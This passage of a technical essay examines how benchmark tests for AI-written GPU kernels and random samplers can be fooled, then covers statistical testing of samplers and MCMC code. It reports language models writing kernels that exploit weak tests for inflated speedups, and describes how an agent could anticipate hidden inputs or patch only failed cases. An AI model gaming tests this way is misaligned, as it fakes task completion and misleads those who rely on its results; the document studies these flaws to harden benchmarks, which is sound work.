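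Scaling also doesn't change how the values are arranged. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating kernels, draws test inputs from ten families chosen to suit each operation. These include sparse values, tied values, sums that nearly cancel, and masks that make the program take different branches.

### Averages of random numbers

After both corrections, 453 kernels still passed and ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the source code of each kernel. Both models flagged the same six. On manual review, the researchers classed four of these as genuine hacks and two as ordinary specialisations to the task's dimensions. The number of wrong kernels is probably higher than four, because Claude alone flagged another eight, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance.

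One of the four hacks computes a hinge loss, which measures how badly a classifier's predictions fit targets of +1 or −1. For a prediction *p* and a target *t*, the loss is max(0, 1 − *pt*). The task is to average this loss over a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions, with one target per column. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that applies the targets to the rows instead, and it ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

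About half of the billion terms in its average are wrong, typically by about 1. The average is still almost exactly right. The predictions lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − *pt* is never negative and the maximum has no effect. With *N* = 32,768, the wrong loss minus the right one is

(1/*N*²) Σ *p*ᵢⱼ(*t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ),

summed over all rows *i* and columns *j*. Each prediction can be written as 1/2 plus a random part with mean 0 and variance 1/12. The halves contribute nothing, because *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ adds up to exactly zero over the whole matrix. For the random parts, (*t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ)² is 4 for about half of the pairs and 0 for the rest, so it averages 2. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore

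√(2/12)/*N* = 1/(*N*√6) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The loss is close to 1, so with both tolerances at 10⁻³ the test allows an error of about 0.002, which is 160 times larger. Even with both tolerances at 10⁻⁴, the allowed error would be 16 times larger.

The hidden inputs don't help either. Multiplying by 3 changes the individual terms, but they still cancel. Negation flips the signs of both the predictions and the targets, so every product *pt* stays the same and the test repeats the original. An input in which the predictions depend on the targets would expose the fault. Suppose half of the targets are +1, and each prediction is 1 where its column's target is +1 and 0 where it is −1. The right loss is 0.5, but the faulty kernel returns 1.0.

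In a cumulative product, each output entry is the product of all the inputs up to that position in its row, which here has 32,768 entries. With inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the product typically shrinks by a factor of *e* at each step. After a little over 100 steps, it drops below the smallest positive FP32 number, and the correct output is zero for the rest of the row. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row when the product reaches zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

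Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack. Once the running product is exactly zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the kernel gives a wrong answer only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. One judge model's argument that the kernel would fail on inputs above 1 is therefore mistaken. The speedup is still misleading, because a row whose product never reached zero would need all 32,768 multiplications.

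Much worse kernels would also pass on these inputs, however. The right output typically falls below 10⁻³ after about seven steps. A kernel that computed the first 25 entries of each row and left the rest at zero would almost certainly pass at that tolerance. Multiplying the inputs by 3 would expose it, because the products then tend to grow, but they grow until the reference overflows. Zhang and colleagues dropped this version of the task for that reason.

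The other two hacks also rely on how random inputs behave. One kernel should divide a set of 32 vectors by their combined length, but it always divides by √32. This is correct when every vector has length 1, which is true unless one of them is zero or nearly zero. The other kernel starts a recurrent network from zeros, while the reference starts from random numbers, but after 512 steps the starting values have almost no effect on the output.

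Deep networks can hide faults in a similar way. Du and colleagues planted faults in 48 complete networks and ran the benchmark's inputs through them. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90 per cent of the faults went undetected, compared with 11 per cent in ResNet-18, which normalises its values along the way. Some of the undetected faults may be impossible to reveal with any valid input, so these percentages are upper limits on the share that better inputs could have caught.

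### Hidden inputs that an agent can predict

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could anticipate four fixed transformations. This would be easy for ReLU because the original inputs are all positive, so each of the four versions contains numbers of only one sign. A kernel could pass all four tests by checking a single entry and returning the input if that entry is positive or zeros if it is negative, but it would fail on an input with mixed signs.

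They also warn that an agent that is told which hidden inputs its kernel failed on could change the kernel to pass on those inputs without fixing the fault. Their study avoided this because each model wrote its kernels in a single turn, without feedback.

When the test inputs and exact dimensions were removed from the prompts for the four hacks, the models wrote kernels without the shortcuts. This result is encouraging, but it covers only four tasks, and an agent that can run the tests may be able to use its own kernel to find out what the inputs look like.

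### Tasks with a constant answer

Sometimes no input can separate a degenerate implementation from a right one, because the right answer never changes. One KernelBench task applies a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring entries), then group normalisation, and then takes the mean of the result. Within a group of *n* values with mean μ and variance σ², the normalised values are

*y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε),

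where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Their sum is (Σ*x*ᵢ − *n*μ)/√(σ² + ε), which is zero because Σ*x*ᵢ = *n*μ. Every group sums to zero, so the mean over all the groups is zero as well, whatever the input.

The correct output is also always zero in two other tasks. One subtracts the mean of a single number from that number, and the other limits values to at most 0 and then to at least 0. GPT-5.5 returned zeros in all three tasks, for reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Returning zeros is correct and efficient here. The fault is in the tasks, which Zhang and colleagues excluded.

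They found the three tasks by running each reference program with three random seeds on all four versions of the inputs and looking for outputs that never changed. Using only the original inputs would have flagged more tasks, mostly deep networks whose outputs were tiny or no longer varied at that scale.

A constant task can sometimes be repaired. PyTorch's group normalisation also multiplies each channel by a scale, which starts at 1, and adds a shift, which starts at 0. If the task gave the channels different random scales, the mean would generally depend on the input again.

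It can be hard to tell from a kernel's code that it always returns the same answer. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe a task that applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel that hard-coded the 1 ran 123 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source still contains the whole convolution that comes before the softmax, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can delete the convolution.

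### How researchers repaired KernelBench

Researchers knew about weak tasks early on. For METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the researchers removed 45 of the 250 tasks. They filtered out tasks if

- all outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01,
- outputs barely changed from one random seed to the next, or
- outputs were too uniform along some dimension.

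The filters caught constant tasks, such as the mean of a softmax, and tasks such as ReLU of *x* − 2, which is zero for any input below 2. They also caught losses and averages, whose values depend less on the seed as the input gets larger. METR repaired some of these by also randomizing the variance of the inputs, so that the average changes between tests.

Lange and colleagues applied similar filters, and the average speedup of their own kernels fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Weak outputs explain only part of that drop. Most of the tasks they excluded had failed a separate check, in which a language model judged whether the reference program was needlessly slow. *KernelFoundry* (2026), a later kernel-writing system, found some of those judgments wrong. Filtering only for small outputs, outputs that barely vary and inputs with little effect would have kept 223 tasks.

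Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised release of the benchmark, repaired tasks where possible and replaced the two that could not be repaired. The maintainers reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax placed after a global mean. They also added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including normal, heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. Normally distributed inputs, which the announcement gives as the default, would have exposed the ReLU shortcut, but the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues reprint in 2026 still draws its inputs from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also found the three constant tasks still in place, although Lange and colleagues had flagged the outputs of two of them in 2025.

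One of the v0.1 changes probably made the inputs less able to expose errors. Many tasks ran so quickly that kernel launch overhead dominated the measured time, so the maintainers enlarged the tensors, which makes errors in averages harder to detect. The hinge-loss gap is proportional to 1/*N*, so at *N* = 32 it would typically be about 0.013, well above the 0.002 that the test allows. A benchmark could measure speed on large inputs and check correctness on both large and small ones, although a kernel might treat the two sizes differently.

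### Running trivial programs first

Running a few deliberately useless programs against the tests would have exposed most of these problems. The table lists five such programs, each with a test it passes. Researchers observed the first two cases, and the other three follow from the same kind of arithmetic as the hinge-loss gap.

| Trivial program | A test it passes |
|---|---|
| Returns zeros | Softmax over 393,216 entries, tolerance 10⁻² |
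| Returns its input | ReLU on positive inputs |
| Returns the mean of the whole input everywhere | Means of rows of 40,000 uniform random numbers, tolerance 10⁻² |
| Returns its output from an earlier test | Hinge loss, tolerance 10⁻² |
| Does a fraction of the work | Hinge loss over 16 of the 32,768 rows, tolerance 10⁻³ |

The last row is the most worrying for a benchmark that rewards speed. A kernel that read only 16 rows would do about one two-thousandth of the work, and its answer would typically be off by 0.0004, a fifth of what the test allows. A tester could start with a program that does half the work, for example by skipping every second row. If it passes, the tester can keep reducing the fraction to see how little work is enough to pass.

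The fourth program stores its own earlier answer. This differs from a kernel reading the reference's answer from reused memory, a problem that belongs under differential testing.

The tester first runs a known correct program on every input and drops any input on which the test rejects it. The tester then runs each trivial program on the remaining inputs. If a trivial program passes on all of them, the test is unfit for use until the tester adds an input that makes that program fail. If no such input exists, the tester has to drop the task.

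An input can be useful even if some trivial program passes on it. Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only ordinary dense random inputs caught. If an input is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads from the wrong position usually gets another zero. So the rule should apply to the whole test, and each trivial program needs to fail on at least one input.

The same check works outside numerical code. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a do-nothing agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. Some of the requests are impossible by design, and for those the scorer counts an unchanged database as success. The do-nothing agent passed 38 per cent of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did.

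### From trivial programs to planted faults

In mutation testing, a close relative of this check, testers make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the changed versions the tests reject. Du and colleagues' planted faults are an example. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes *extreme* mutation, in which the tester deletes the entire body of a method (a named piece of a program) and makes it return a fixed value. If all the tests still pass, the method is pseudo-tested. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) stresses that the tests do execute such methods, so measuring how much code the tests run would not reveal the problem.

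Pseudo-tested methods are common even when nobody is trying to fool the tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1 per cent of the methods examined were pseudo-tested. *Descartes* (2018), a tool for finding such methods, tries more than one return value, such as 0 and 1. Trying several values is sensible for kernels too, because a single constant may happen to be close to the right answer.

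Trivial programs are worth running first because they skip the most work, so a search for speed will favour them if they pass. But a test can reject all of them and still accept the hinge loss with its targets on the wrong axis. Finding inputs that expose faults like that takes ordinary mutation testing, which makes many small changes to a correct kernel.

Du and colleagues used their planted faults to find, for each task, the smallest set of inputs that would catch the most faults. Two chosen inputs per task caught 98.0 per cent of the faults, compared with 83.1 per cent for the benchmark's five random inputs. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8 per cent. Usually one of the two was an ordinary random input and the other was aimed at a particular weakness.

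They also had a language model write inputs to catch 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed. Random inputs of varying magnitude caught 21.6 per cent of these. The model's inputs caught 42.9 per cent when it was told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs, 57.3 per cent when it was shown the code of actual faults, and 61.0 per cent when it was given a list of fault types and safe magnitudes. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the model produced more sets of inputs in that condition. Even so, a general description of the faults seems at least as useful as a handful of specific examples.

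Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest having a language model read each submitted kernel and write inputs to break it. The agent could not prepare for those inputs as it could for four fixed ones. But each kernel would face a different test, and someone would have to check that no new input makes a correct kernel fail.

A weakness of mutation testing is that someone must decide what to do with changes that no test catches. Some of them leave the program's behaviour the same, but removing those by hand can introduce errors. In *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for hardware designs, the program that generated the faults silently left out some of them for 12 of the 60 tasks because a maintainer had reasoned that they could not affect the output. The developers later traced an error in their results to this list of exclusions. Du and colleagues avoid this judgment by counting a fault only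 once they have an input that exposes it, so a real fault that nobody has yet exposed never counts against the test.

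## Statistical tests of samplers: error rates and sample sizes

Suppose a program should return draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A tester takes 10,000 draws and passes the program if their mean is within 0.05 of 0 and their variance is within 0.05 of 1. A correct sampler fails this test about once in 2,500 runs. But a program that alternates between +1 and −1 passes every time without using any random numbers, because its output also has mean 0 and variance 1.

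Many distributions share the same mean and variance, so a better test has to compare whole distributions, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values *x*, between the share of draws that are at most *x* and the probability that a correct draw is at most *x*. For *x* just below 1, half of the alternating program's draws are at most *x*, while the normal probability is 0.841, so the gap is 0.341. With *n* draws, a correct sampler's gap exceeds about 1.36/√*n* only 5 per cent of the time. For 10,000 draws that limit is 0.0136, so the test easily rejects the alternating program. The test ignores the order of the draws, though, so a non-random program with the right frequencies would still pass.

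### Significance level, p-value and power

A statistical test assumes that the sampler is correct (the *null hypothesis*) and computes a statistic that tends to grow as the draws depart from that assumption. The *p-value* is the probability that a correct sampler would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The tester chooses a *significance level* in advance, often 5 per cent, and rejects the program if the p-value is at or below it. The significance level is therefore the rate at which the test rejects correct samplers.

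For samplers with a fixed set of outcomes, such as dice, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. If outcome *i* appears *O*ᵢ times, and a correct sampler would return it *E*ᵢ times on average, the statistic is

Σ (*O*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)²/*E*ᵢ.

With *k* outcomes, the chi-squared statistic for a correct sampler averages *k* − 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2*k*). When the tester has a reference implementation but no formula for the probabilities, a two-sample test can compare the draws of the two programs. This test is less sensitive because both samples are noisy. With 10,000 draws from each program, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is 0.0192, compared with 0.0136 for a one-sample test with 10,000 draws.

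A high p-value doesn't show that a program is correct, because the test may have had little chance of catching the fault. The loaded die from the first section, which shows a six on 18 per cent of rolls instead of 16.7, fails a test with 600 rolls only about 9 per cent of the time. At a 5 per cent significance level, the power rises to 42 per cent with 2,400 rolls and 90 per cent with 8,400. Halving the bias would roughly quadruple the number of rolls needed.

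Power also depends on the kind of fault. Some fast generators of normal numbers handle extreme values in a separate, slower branch, so an agent could save time by deleting it. If the resulting program never returns a value beyond ±3, its distribution differs from the normal by at most 0.00135 at any point. That is a tenth of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit for 10,000 draws, so that test will almost never detect the fault. The program usually passes the test of mean and variance too. But a correct sampler returns about 27 values beyond ±3 in 10,000 draws, and its chance of returning none is about two in a trillion, so counting those values would catch the fault. Before relying on a test, a tester should therefore list the faults that matter and work out how often the test would catch each one.

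### The cost of failing correct programs

A correct program that takes 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Dividing the level by the number of tests, to 0.25 per cent each, brings that chance down to about 5 per cent.

A sampler test in Apache TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs, makes 1,000 draws from each of ten distributions over five outcomes. The observed frequency of an outcome with probability p must be within 0.02 + 0.05p of p. For a correct sampler and an outcome with probability 0.2, the frequency falls outside this range about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the test makes 50 comparisons, so if all the outcomes were equally likely, a correct sampler would fail the test in about half of all runs.

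The easiest way to stop such failures is to loosen the test. In the kernel libraries that Shi searched, developers loosened tolerances far more often than they tightened them. For random programs, loosening a test can remove what little power it has. If the test with 600 rolls accepts 70 to 130 sixes instead of 80 to 120, false rejections fall to under 0.1 per cent, but the chance of catching the loaded die falls to under 1 per cent.

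Making more draws is a better remedy. Catching the loaded die 90 per cent of the time takes about 8,400 rolls if the test may reject one fair die in 20, and about 30,000 if it may reject only one in a million. Making 3.6 times as many rolls therefore cuts the false rejection rate by a factor of 50,000.

*Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* (Gandy and Scott, 2020) reduces the computation further by making extra draws only when the first ones look suspicious. The tester sets an overall false-rejection rate and a maximum number of rounds, and the procedure calculates the limits for each round. For a false-rejection rate of three in a million and at most three rounds, the limits are as follows.

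| Round | Reject if the p-value is at most | Accept if the p-value is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the p-value falls between the two limits, the program goes on to the next round, with fresh draws and a sample that can be larger than the first round's. A correct sampler passes in the first round 99 per cent of the time. It reaches the second round 1 per cent of the time and the third 0.01 per cent of the time, so each round adds one false rejection in a million. Simply letting a failing program try again does not account for error rates in this way.

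A wrong program passes outright if its first p-value is above about 0.01, so the whole procedure can't have more power than an ordinary 1 per cent test on the first round's draws. For the loaded die and a first round of 8,400 rolls, that limits the power to about 75 per cent. The first round has to be large enough that the important faults are likely to give p-values below that threshold.

### FlashInfer-Bench's check on token samplers

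A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Many systems first apply a mask that forbids unlikely tokens. *Top-k* masks keep a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and *top-p* masks keep just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a given total probability. FlashInfer-Bench (Xing et al., January 2026) is one of the few kernel benchmarks that include such samplers.

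The benchmark computes the correct distribution from the input probabilities and the mask, runs the kernel many times and records how often each token appears. It then computes the *total variation distance* between the observed frequencies and the correct probabilities. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. The kernel fails if the distance exceeds a set threshold or if the kernel ever returns a token that the mask forbids.

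The rule on forbidden tokens is the stronger of these checks, because a correct kernel never returns one, so a single occurrence proves a fault. With 10,000 draws, the rule has a 95 per cent chance of catching a kernel that returns forbidden tokens on 0.03 per cent of draws. But it does not detect wrong probabilities among the allowed tokens.

The documentation of FlashInfer-Bench gives a default threshold of 0.2, which is loose enough for some incorrect kernels to pass. Suppose a top-p kernel should keep tokens until they reach 90 per cent of the probability but stops at 75 per cent. With enough draws it passes, because its distance from the correct distribution is about 1 − 0.75/0.9 = 0.17 and it never returns a forbidden token. If one token has a probability above 0.8, a kernel that always returns that token also has a distance below 0.2. The benchmark would catch this kernel on a flatter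 distribution.

Kernels usually process a batch of distributions at once, one per row, and an earlier version of the check pooled the draws for the whole batch into one table of frequencies. It would have missed a kernel that swapped two rows' distributions, because the pooled frequencies would not have changed. In October 2025 a contributor, zanderjiang (2025), proposed computing the distance separately for each row and judging the kernel by the largest. The proposal divided 500,000 draws among the rows, so each distribution in a batch of 50 would get 10,000.

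### The noise floor

Even a correct sampler has a distance above zero, because its observed frequencies never match the probabilities exactly. The size of this noise floor is easy to estimate for *k* equally likely outcomes and *n* draws. Each outcome appears about *n*/*k* times, with a standard deviation of about √(*n*/*k*), so its observed frequency has a standard deviation of about 1/√(*kn*). If the count is roughly normal, the average absolute error is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. Adding this up over *k* outcomes and halving it gives

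½ · *k* · √(2/π) · 1/√(*kn*) = √(*k*/(2π*n*)).

| Outcomes | Draws | Distance for a correct sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 128,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.045 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 0.92 |

The formula doesn't apply to the last row, where it would give 1.43, which is impossible because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. It fails because there are far fewer draws than outcomes, so most outcomes never appear and the counts are far from normally distributed. Every outcome that does appear is over-represented, so the distance equals the share of outcomes that never appear, about e^(−*n*/*k*) = e^(−0.078) = 0.92.

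A correct sampler would therefore fail a threshold of 0.2 on 128,000 equally likely tokens unless it made about four draws per token, or half a million in total. Equally likely tokens are the noisiest case. Real token distributions usually have much lower noise floors because they concentrate on far fewer tokens, especially after a mask. But a correct sampler can also fail when a mask leaves only a few dozen tokens. With 50 equally likely tokens and 100 draws, its average distance is about 0.27. The documented default is 100 sampling rounds, so the test has to make many draws from each distribution in each round for the threshold to work.

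No single threshold suits every distribution, because one that is high enough for a flat distribution is far too loose for a concentrated one. The tester knows the correct probabilities, so for each input they can simulate a correct sampler thousands of times and set the threshold just above the distances it produces. For 512 equally likely outcomes and 10,000 draws, a correct sampler's distance stays below about 0.095 in 95 per cent of runs, so a threshold of 0.2 is more than twice as high as necessary.

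### FlashSampling's chi-squared tests

*FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel that draws tokens while still computing their scores. It adds random noise to each token's score and returns the token with the highest total. If the noise has the form −log(−log *U*), with *U* uniform between 0 and 1, this gives exactly the right distribution without calculating the probabilities. The kernel can process the vocabulary in blocks and keep only the token with the highest total from each block.

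Ruiz and colleagues used chi-squared tests to compare a sampler with a PyTorch reference. They found no significant difference with 10,000 draws from a vocabulary of 512 or with 10 million draws from a vocabulary of 128,000 (p = 0.65 for the larger test).

These tests are much more sensitive than a threshold of 0.2. One example is a sampler that should make all tokens equally likely but makes half of them slightly too likely and the other half too unlikely by the same proportion. With 512 tokens and 10,000 draws, a 5 per cent chi-squared test has 90 per cent power to detect this error when the true distance is about 0.05. With 128,000 tokens and 10 million draws, it has the same power at a distance of only 0.006, where each probability is off by 1.2 per cent. Both distances are below the noise floor, but the test can detect them because the noise floor is so predictable that even a small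 rise above it stands out.

The chi-squared test is much weaker against a fault that affects a single token. A kernel that mishandles the end of its final block, for example, might never return the last token in the vocabulary. A correct sampler would return that token about 78 times in 10 million draws, so the fault adds about 78 to a statistic whose standard deviation is about 506. The test rejects the faulty kernel about 7 per cent of the time, barely more often than it rejects a correct one. Checking the most extreme count would catch the fault, because the missing token's count is almost nine standard deviations too low and the limit would be about five, even after allowing for 128,000 comparisons.

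Ruiz and colleagues also ran a language model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It answered 89.4 per cent correctly with their kernel and 88.4 per cent with the standard sampler at the same settings, a difference that is not significant. This is useful evidence that the kernel works inside a full system, but weak evidence that it samples from the correct distribution, because a kernel that always returned the most likely token might well score about the same.

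### How many draws a test needs

Computer scientists call this problem *identity testing*. The test is given a target distribution over *k* outcomes and must distinguish a sampler that matches it exactly from one at a total variation distance of at least ε. It must be right at least two thirds of the time in both cases. According to Canonne's *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (2020), this takes on the order of √*k*/ε² draws. Paninski proved this for equally likely outcomes, provided ε is not too small, and Valiant and Valiant extended it to any known target and showed that concentrated targets need fewer draws.

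For 128,000 outcomes and a distance of 0.1, √*k*/ε² is about 36,000. Estimating every probability well enough to measure the distance directly would take on the order of *k*/ε² draws, or about 13 million. Both figures omit constant factors, but these don't account for the gap between them.

A test that counts repeats can work with fewer draws than there are outcomes. In 10,000 draws from 128,000 equally likely outcomes, about 380 draws return an outcome that has already appeared. If the sampler uses only half of the outcomes, the number is about 740. This count varies by only about 20 from run to run, so the two samplers are easy to tell apart, even though most outcomes never appear in either case.

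The total variation distance contains the same information. It is 0.9248 for the correct sampler and 0.9277 for the one that uses half of the outcomes, with random variation below 0.0002. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* that, when the outcomes are equally likely, comparing this distance with a well-chosen threshold needs as few draws as any test can, up to a constant factor. Earlier researchers had assumed that it could not work with so few draws. So the total variation distance is a good statistic for FlashInfer-Bench, and the weakness is the fixed threshold.

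The usual way to reduce a test's error probability to δ is to repeat the test and take the majority verdict, which multiplies the number of draws by about log(1/δ). When there are many possible outcomes, the test by Diakonikolas and colleagues multiplies it by only about the square root of log(1/δ). Going from one error in three to one in a million then takes about 3.5 times as many draws with their test, compared with about 13 times as many with repetition.

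These results assume that a correct sampler matches the target exactly, which real samplers rarely do. Uddalok Sarkar notes in *Assessing the Quality of Samplers* that standard libraries draw from the binomial distribution using heuristics, which cause small deviations, as does rounding. An exact test with enough draws would reject such a library. A *tolerant* test is instead designed to accept any sampler within a small distance of the target and reject those beyond a larger distance. For *k* equally likely outcomes, Canonne and Wimmer (2021) report that this takes on the order of *k*/log *k* draws, compared with √*k* for an exact test. With 128,000 outcomes, that is about 30 times as many, again ignoring constants. A compromise that needs fewer draws is to run an exact test with just enough to catch the deviations that matter, since it will usually miss much smaller ones.

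Comparing samplers can take far fewer queries when their probabilities are available than when only draws are. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* considers two systems that run the same language model but might produce different distributions over whole texts. For texts of *n* tokens, with up to *K* possible tokens at each step, estimating the distance to within ε takes on the order of *n*/ε² queries if the systems provide their scores for each token. The paper's method for draws alone takes about *n*²*K*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An oracle for a sampling kernel could also require the kernel to output its probabilities and compare them numerically with the reference. It would still need to test the draws, because a kernel could output the right probabilities but sample from a different distribution.

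### Tests for Markov chain code

Bayesian statisticians often cannot draw directly from their target distribution, the *posterior*, which is the distribution of an unknown parameter θ given observed data *y*. The posterior follows from a *prior* distribution for θ and a model of how θ generates *y*. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) programs approximate it by moving θ in small random steps, each designed so that if θ is a draw from the posterior before the step, it still is afterward. Successive draws are dependent, so the standard tests reject correct programs more often than their stated level allows.

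Testers can work around the missing reference by simulating the data as well. They draw θ from the prior and then draw *y* from the model given θ. That θ is an exact draw from the posterior given *y*. Gandy and Scott's two-sample test starts the chain at this θ, runs it for a few steps and records the final θ. If the steps are correct, the final θ and *y* together have the same distribution as a pair drawn directly. Each repetition uses fresh data, so the results are independent and the false-rejection rate is exactly what the tester chose. Geweke's earlier method, published in 2004, also compares two ways of drawing θ and *y*, but it uses one long chain whose dependent draws make the false-rejection rate hard to control.

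Simulation-based calibration also draws θ and *y*, but it then runs the program on *y* alone and finds the rank of θ among the program's draws. If the program is correct and its draws are independent, every rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks over many repetitions should be flat. Testers of MCMC programs usually thin the draws, keeping only every tenth or hundredth, for example, to make them nearly independent. Gandy and Scott also give a rank test that needs no thinning. It places θ at a random position in the chain and runs the chain forwards and backwards from there, which works for the many MCMC methods whose steps are reversible.

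Both approaches accept some degenerate implementations. Gandy and Scott say their tests check whether the steps preserve the posterior, not how well the chain explores it. A program that never moves θ preserves every distribution, so it passes, and it is also the fastest possible program. Simulation-based calibration catches it if the chain starts somewhere other than the true θ. But Modrák (2022) points out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the published versions of that method could never detect a program that ignores the data and draws from the prior. The true θ also came from the prior, so its rank among such draws is uniform.

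Modrák solves this by ranking the draws by a quantity that depends on the data. The likelihood, the probability of *y* given θ, works especially well. Because the true θ generated the data, they tend to be more probable under it than under random draws from the prior, so its rank is too often near the top. The likelihood also helps the two-sample test. The table shows the results for both degenerate programs, assuming enough repetitions and, for simulation-based calibration, a chain that starts away from the true θ.

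| Test | Never moves θ | Ignores the data, draws from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample, comparing θ only | passes | passes |
| Two-sample, comparing the likelihood | passes | fails |
| Calibration, ranking by θ | fails | passes |
| Calibration, ranking by the likelihood | fails | fails |

A tester who chooses the two-sample test for its exact false-rejection rate can add a separate check that the chain moves. Checking only that θ changes is not enough, because a program could make tiny correct steps and explore almost nothing.

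Some faults in MCMC code can be found without any draws. *Testing MCMC code* (2014), a tutorial, recommends keeping the probability calculations separate from the code that makes the draws, so that unit tests can check them on their own. Many samplers update one variable *x* at a time from its distribution given all the others, *z*. For any two values *a* and *b*, that distribution has to satisfy

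*p*(*a* | *z*)/*p*(*b* | *z*) = *p*(*a*, *z*)/*p*(*b*, *z*).

A program can calculate both sides and compare them. The only error is rounding, so the tolerance can be tight. A single comparison then exposes an algebra mistake that would shift the draws by a fraction of a per cent, which would otherwise take thousands of simulated chains to detect.

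## Samplers that match the distribution without being random

The tests in the previous section mostly check whether each value appears as often as it should. A program can get these frequencies right and still be a bad sampler, because users may need up to four things from it.

- **The right marginal distribution**, meaning the distribution of a single draw on its own. Someone who wants only the average of a smooth function needs nothing more, and evenly spaced points usually give a better estimate than random ones.
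- **Independence between successive draws.** Simulations need this. If the gaps between customers come out in increasing order, a simulated queue starts with a rush and ends almost empty, even if the gaps have the right distribution overall.
- **Independence across a batch.** A user who asks a language model for 250 answers to one question wants 250 separate attempts. If all the rows of the batch share their random numbers, the user gets the same answer 250 times.
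- **Unpredictability.** L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007), in *TestU01*, which presents a library of randomness tests, name cryptography and casino gambling machines as uses that also need this.

### A fit that is too good

Suppose a program should return *n* draws from the standard normal distribution but instead returns evenly spaced quantiles, so its *i*-th output is the value that a normal variable falls below with probability (*i* − 0.5)/*n*. With 10,000 outputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.00005, the smallest possible for that many numbers. A correct sampler's gap averages about 0.0087. The usual test rejects only gaps above 0.0136, so the program passes without any randomness.

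The tester can also reject gaps below 0.003, which a correct sampler produces only about once in 100,000 runs. Similarly, L'Ecuyer and Simard count a p-value within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0 or 1 as a clear failure. A p-value that close to 1 can mean that the numbers are too uniform.

A test can also detect the program from the order of its outputs. They increase from first to last, so the correlation between consecutive outputs is nearly 1, whereas for 10,000 independent draws it stays within 0.02 of zero about 95 per cent of the time. The program could pass this check by shuffling its outputs. But a fixed shuffle would make two calls return identical lists, and a new random shuffle each time would still fail the lower limit on the gap.

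Token samplers have the same problem. The FlashInfer-Bench check that zanderjiang proposed copies the input batch until it has about 10,000 rows, then runs the kernel on all of them 50 times. A kernel could pass this check by numbering the rows from 0 and using (row + 0.5)/(number of rows) as its "random" number *U*. In a batch of 50 distributions, each distribution would have 200 copies spaced 50 rows apart, so its values of *U* would be evenly spread between 0 and 1. For a distribution with 50 equally likely tokens, each token would appear exactly four times per call, and the total variation distance would be 0, compared with about 0.03 for a correct sampler. But on a single row, the kernel would return the same token every time.

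### One random number for a whole batch

Suppose the kernel generates one good random number per call and uses it for every row. Each row has the right distribution, and successive calls are independent. A test that takes one draw per row from each call and checks each row separately can't detect the fault, however many calls it makes.

zanderjiang's check would often catch this kernel by accident, because all 200 copies of a distribution would return the same token. The 10,000 draws would really be 50 draws, each counted 200 times. With 50 equally likely tokens, the distance would be about 0.36, well above the documented threshold of 0.2. But a kernel that shared one number among each group of 32 neighbouring rows would pass, because copies of the same distribution are 50 rows apart and never fall into the same group.

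A more direct test uses a batch of 50 identical rows and counts the different tokens returned. With 50 equally likely tokens, a correct sampler returns about 32 different ones, give or take two or three. The kernel with one shared number returns only one token. A kernel that adds 1/50 to the shared number for each new row, wrapping around at 1, returns all 50. This test therefore also needs both an upper and a lower limit.

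More generally, the tester can record the pair of tokens from two rows, or from two successive calls, and compare the pairs' frequencies with those expected under independence. There are *k*² possible pairs of *k* tokens, so the number of draws needed rises from the order of √*k*/ε² to the order of *k*/ε². For 128,000 tokens, that is about 360 times as many. Sorting the tokens into ten groups leaves 100 possible pairs, but the test then misses any dependence that appears only within groups.

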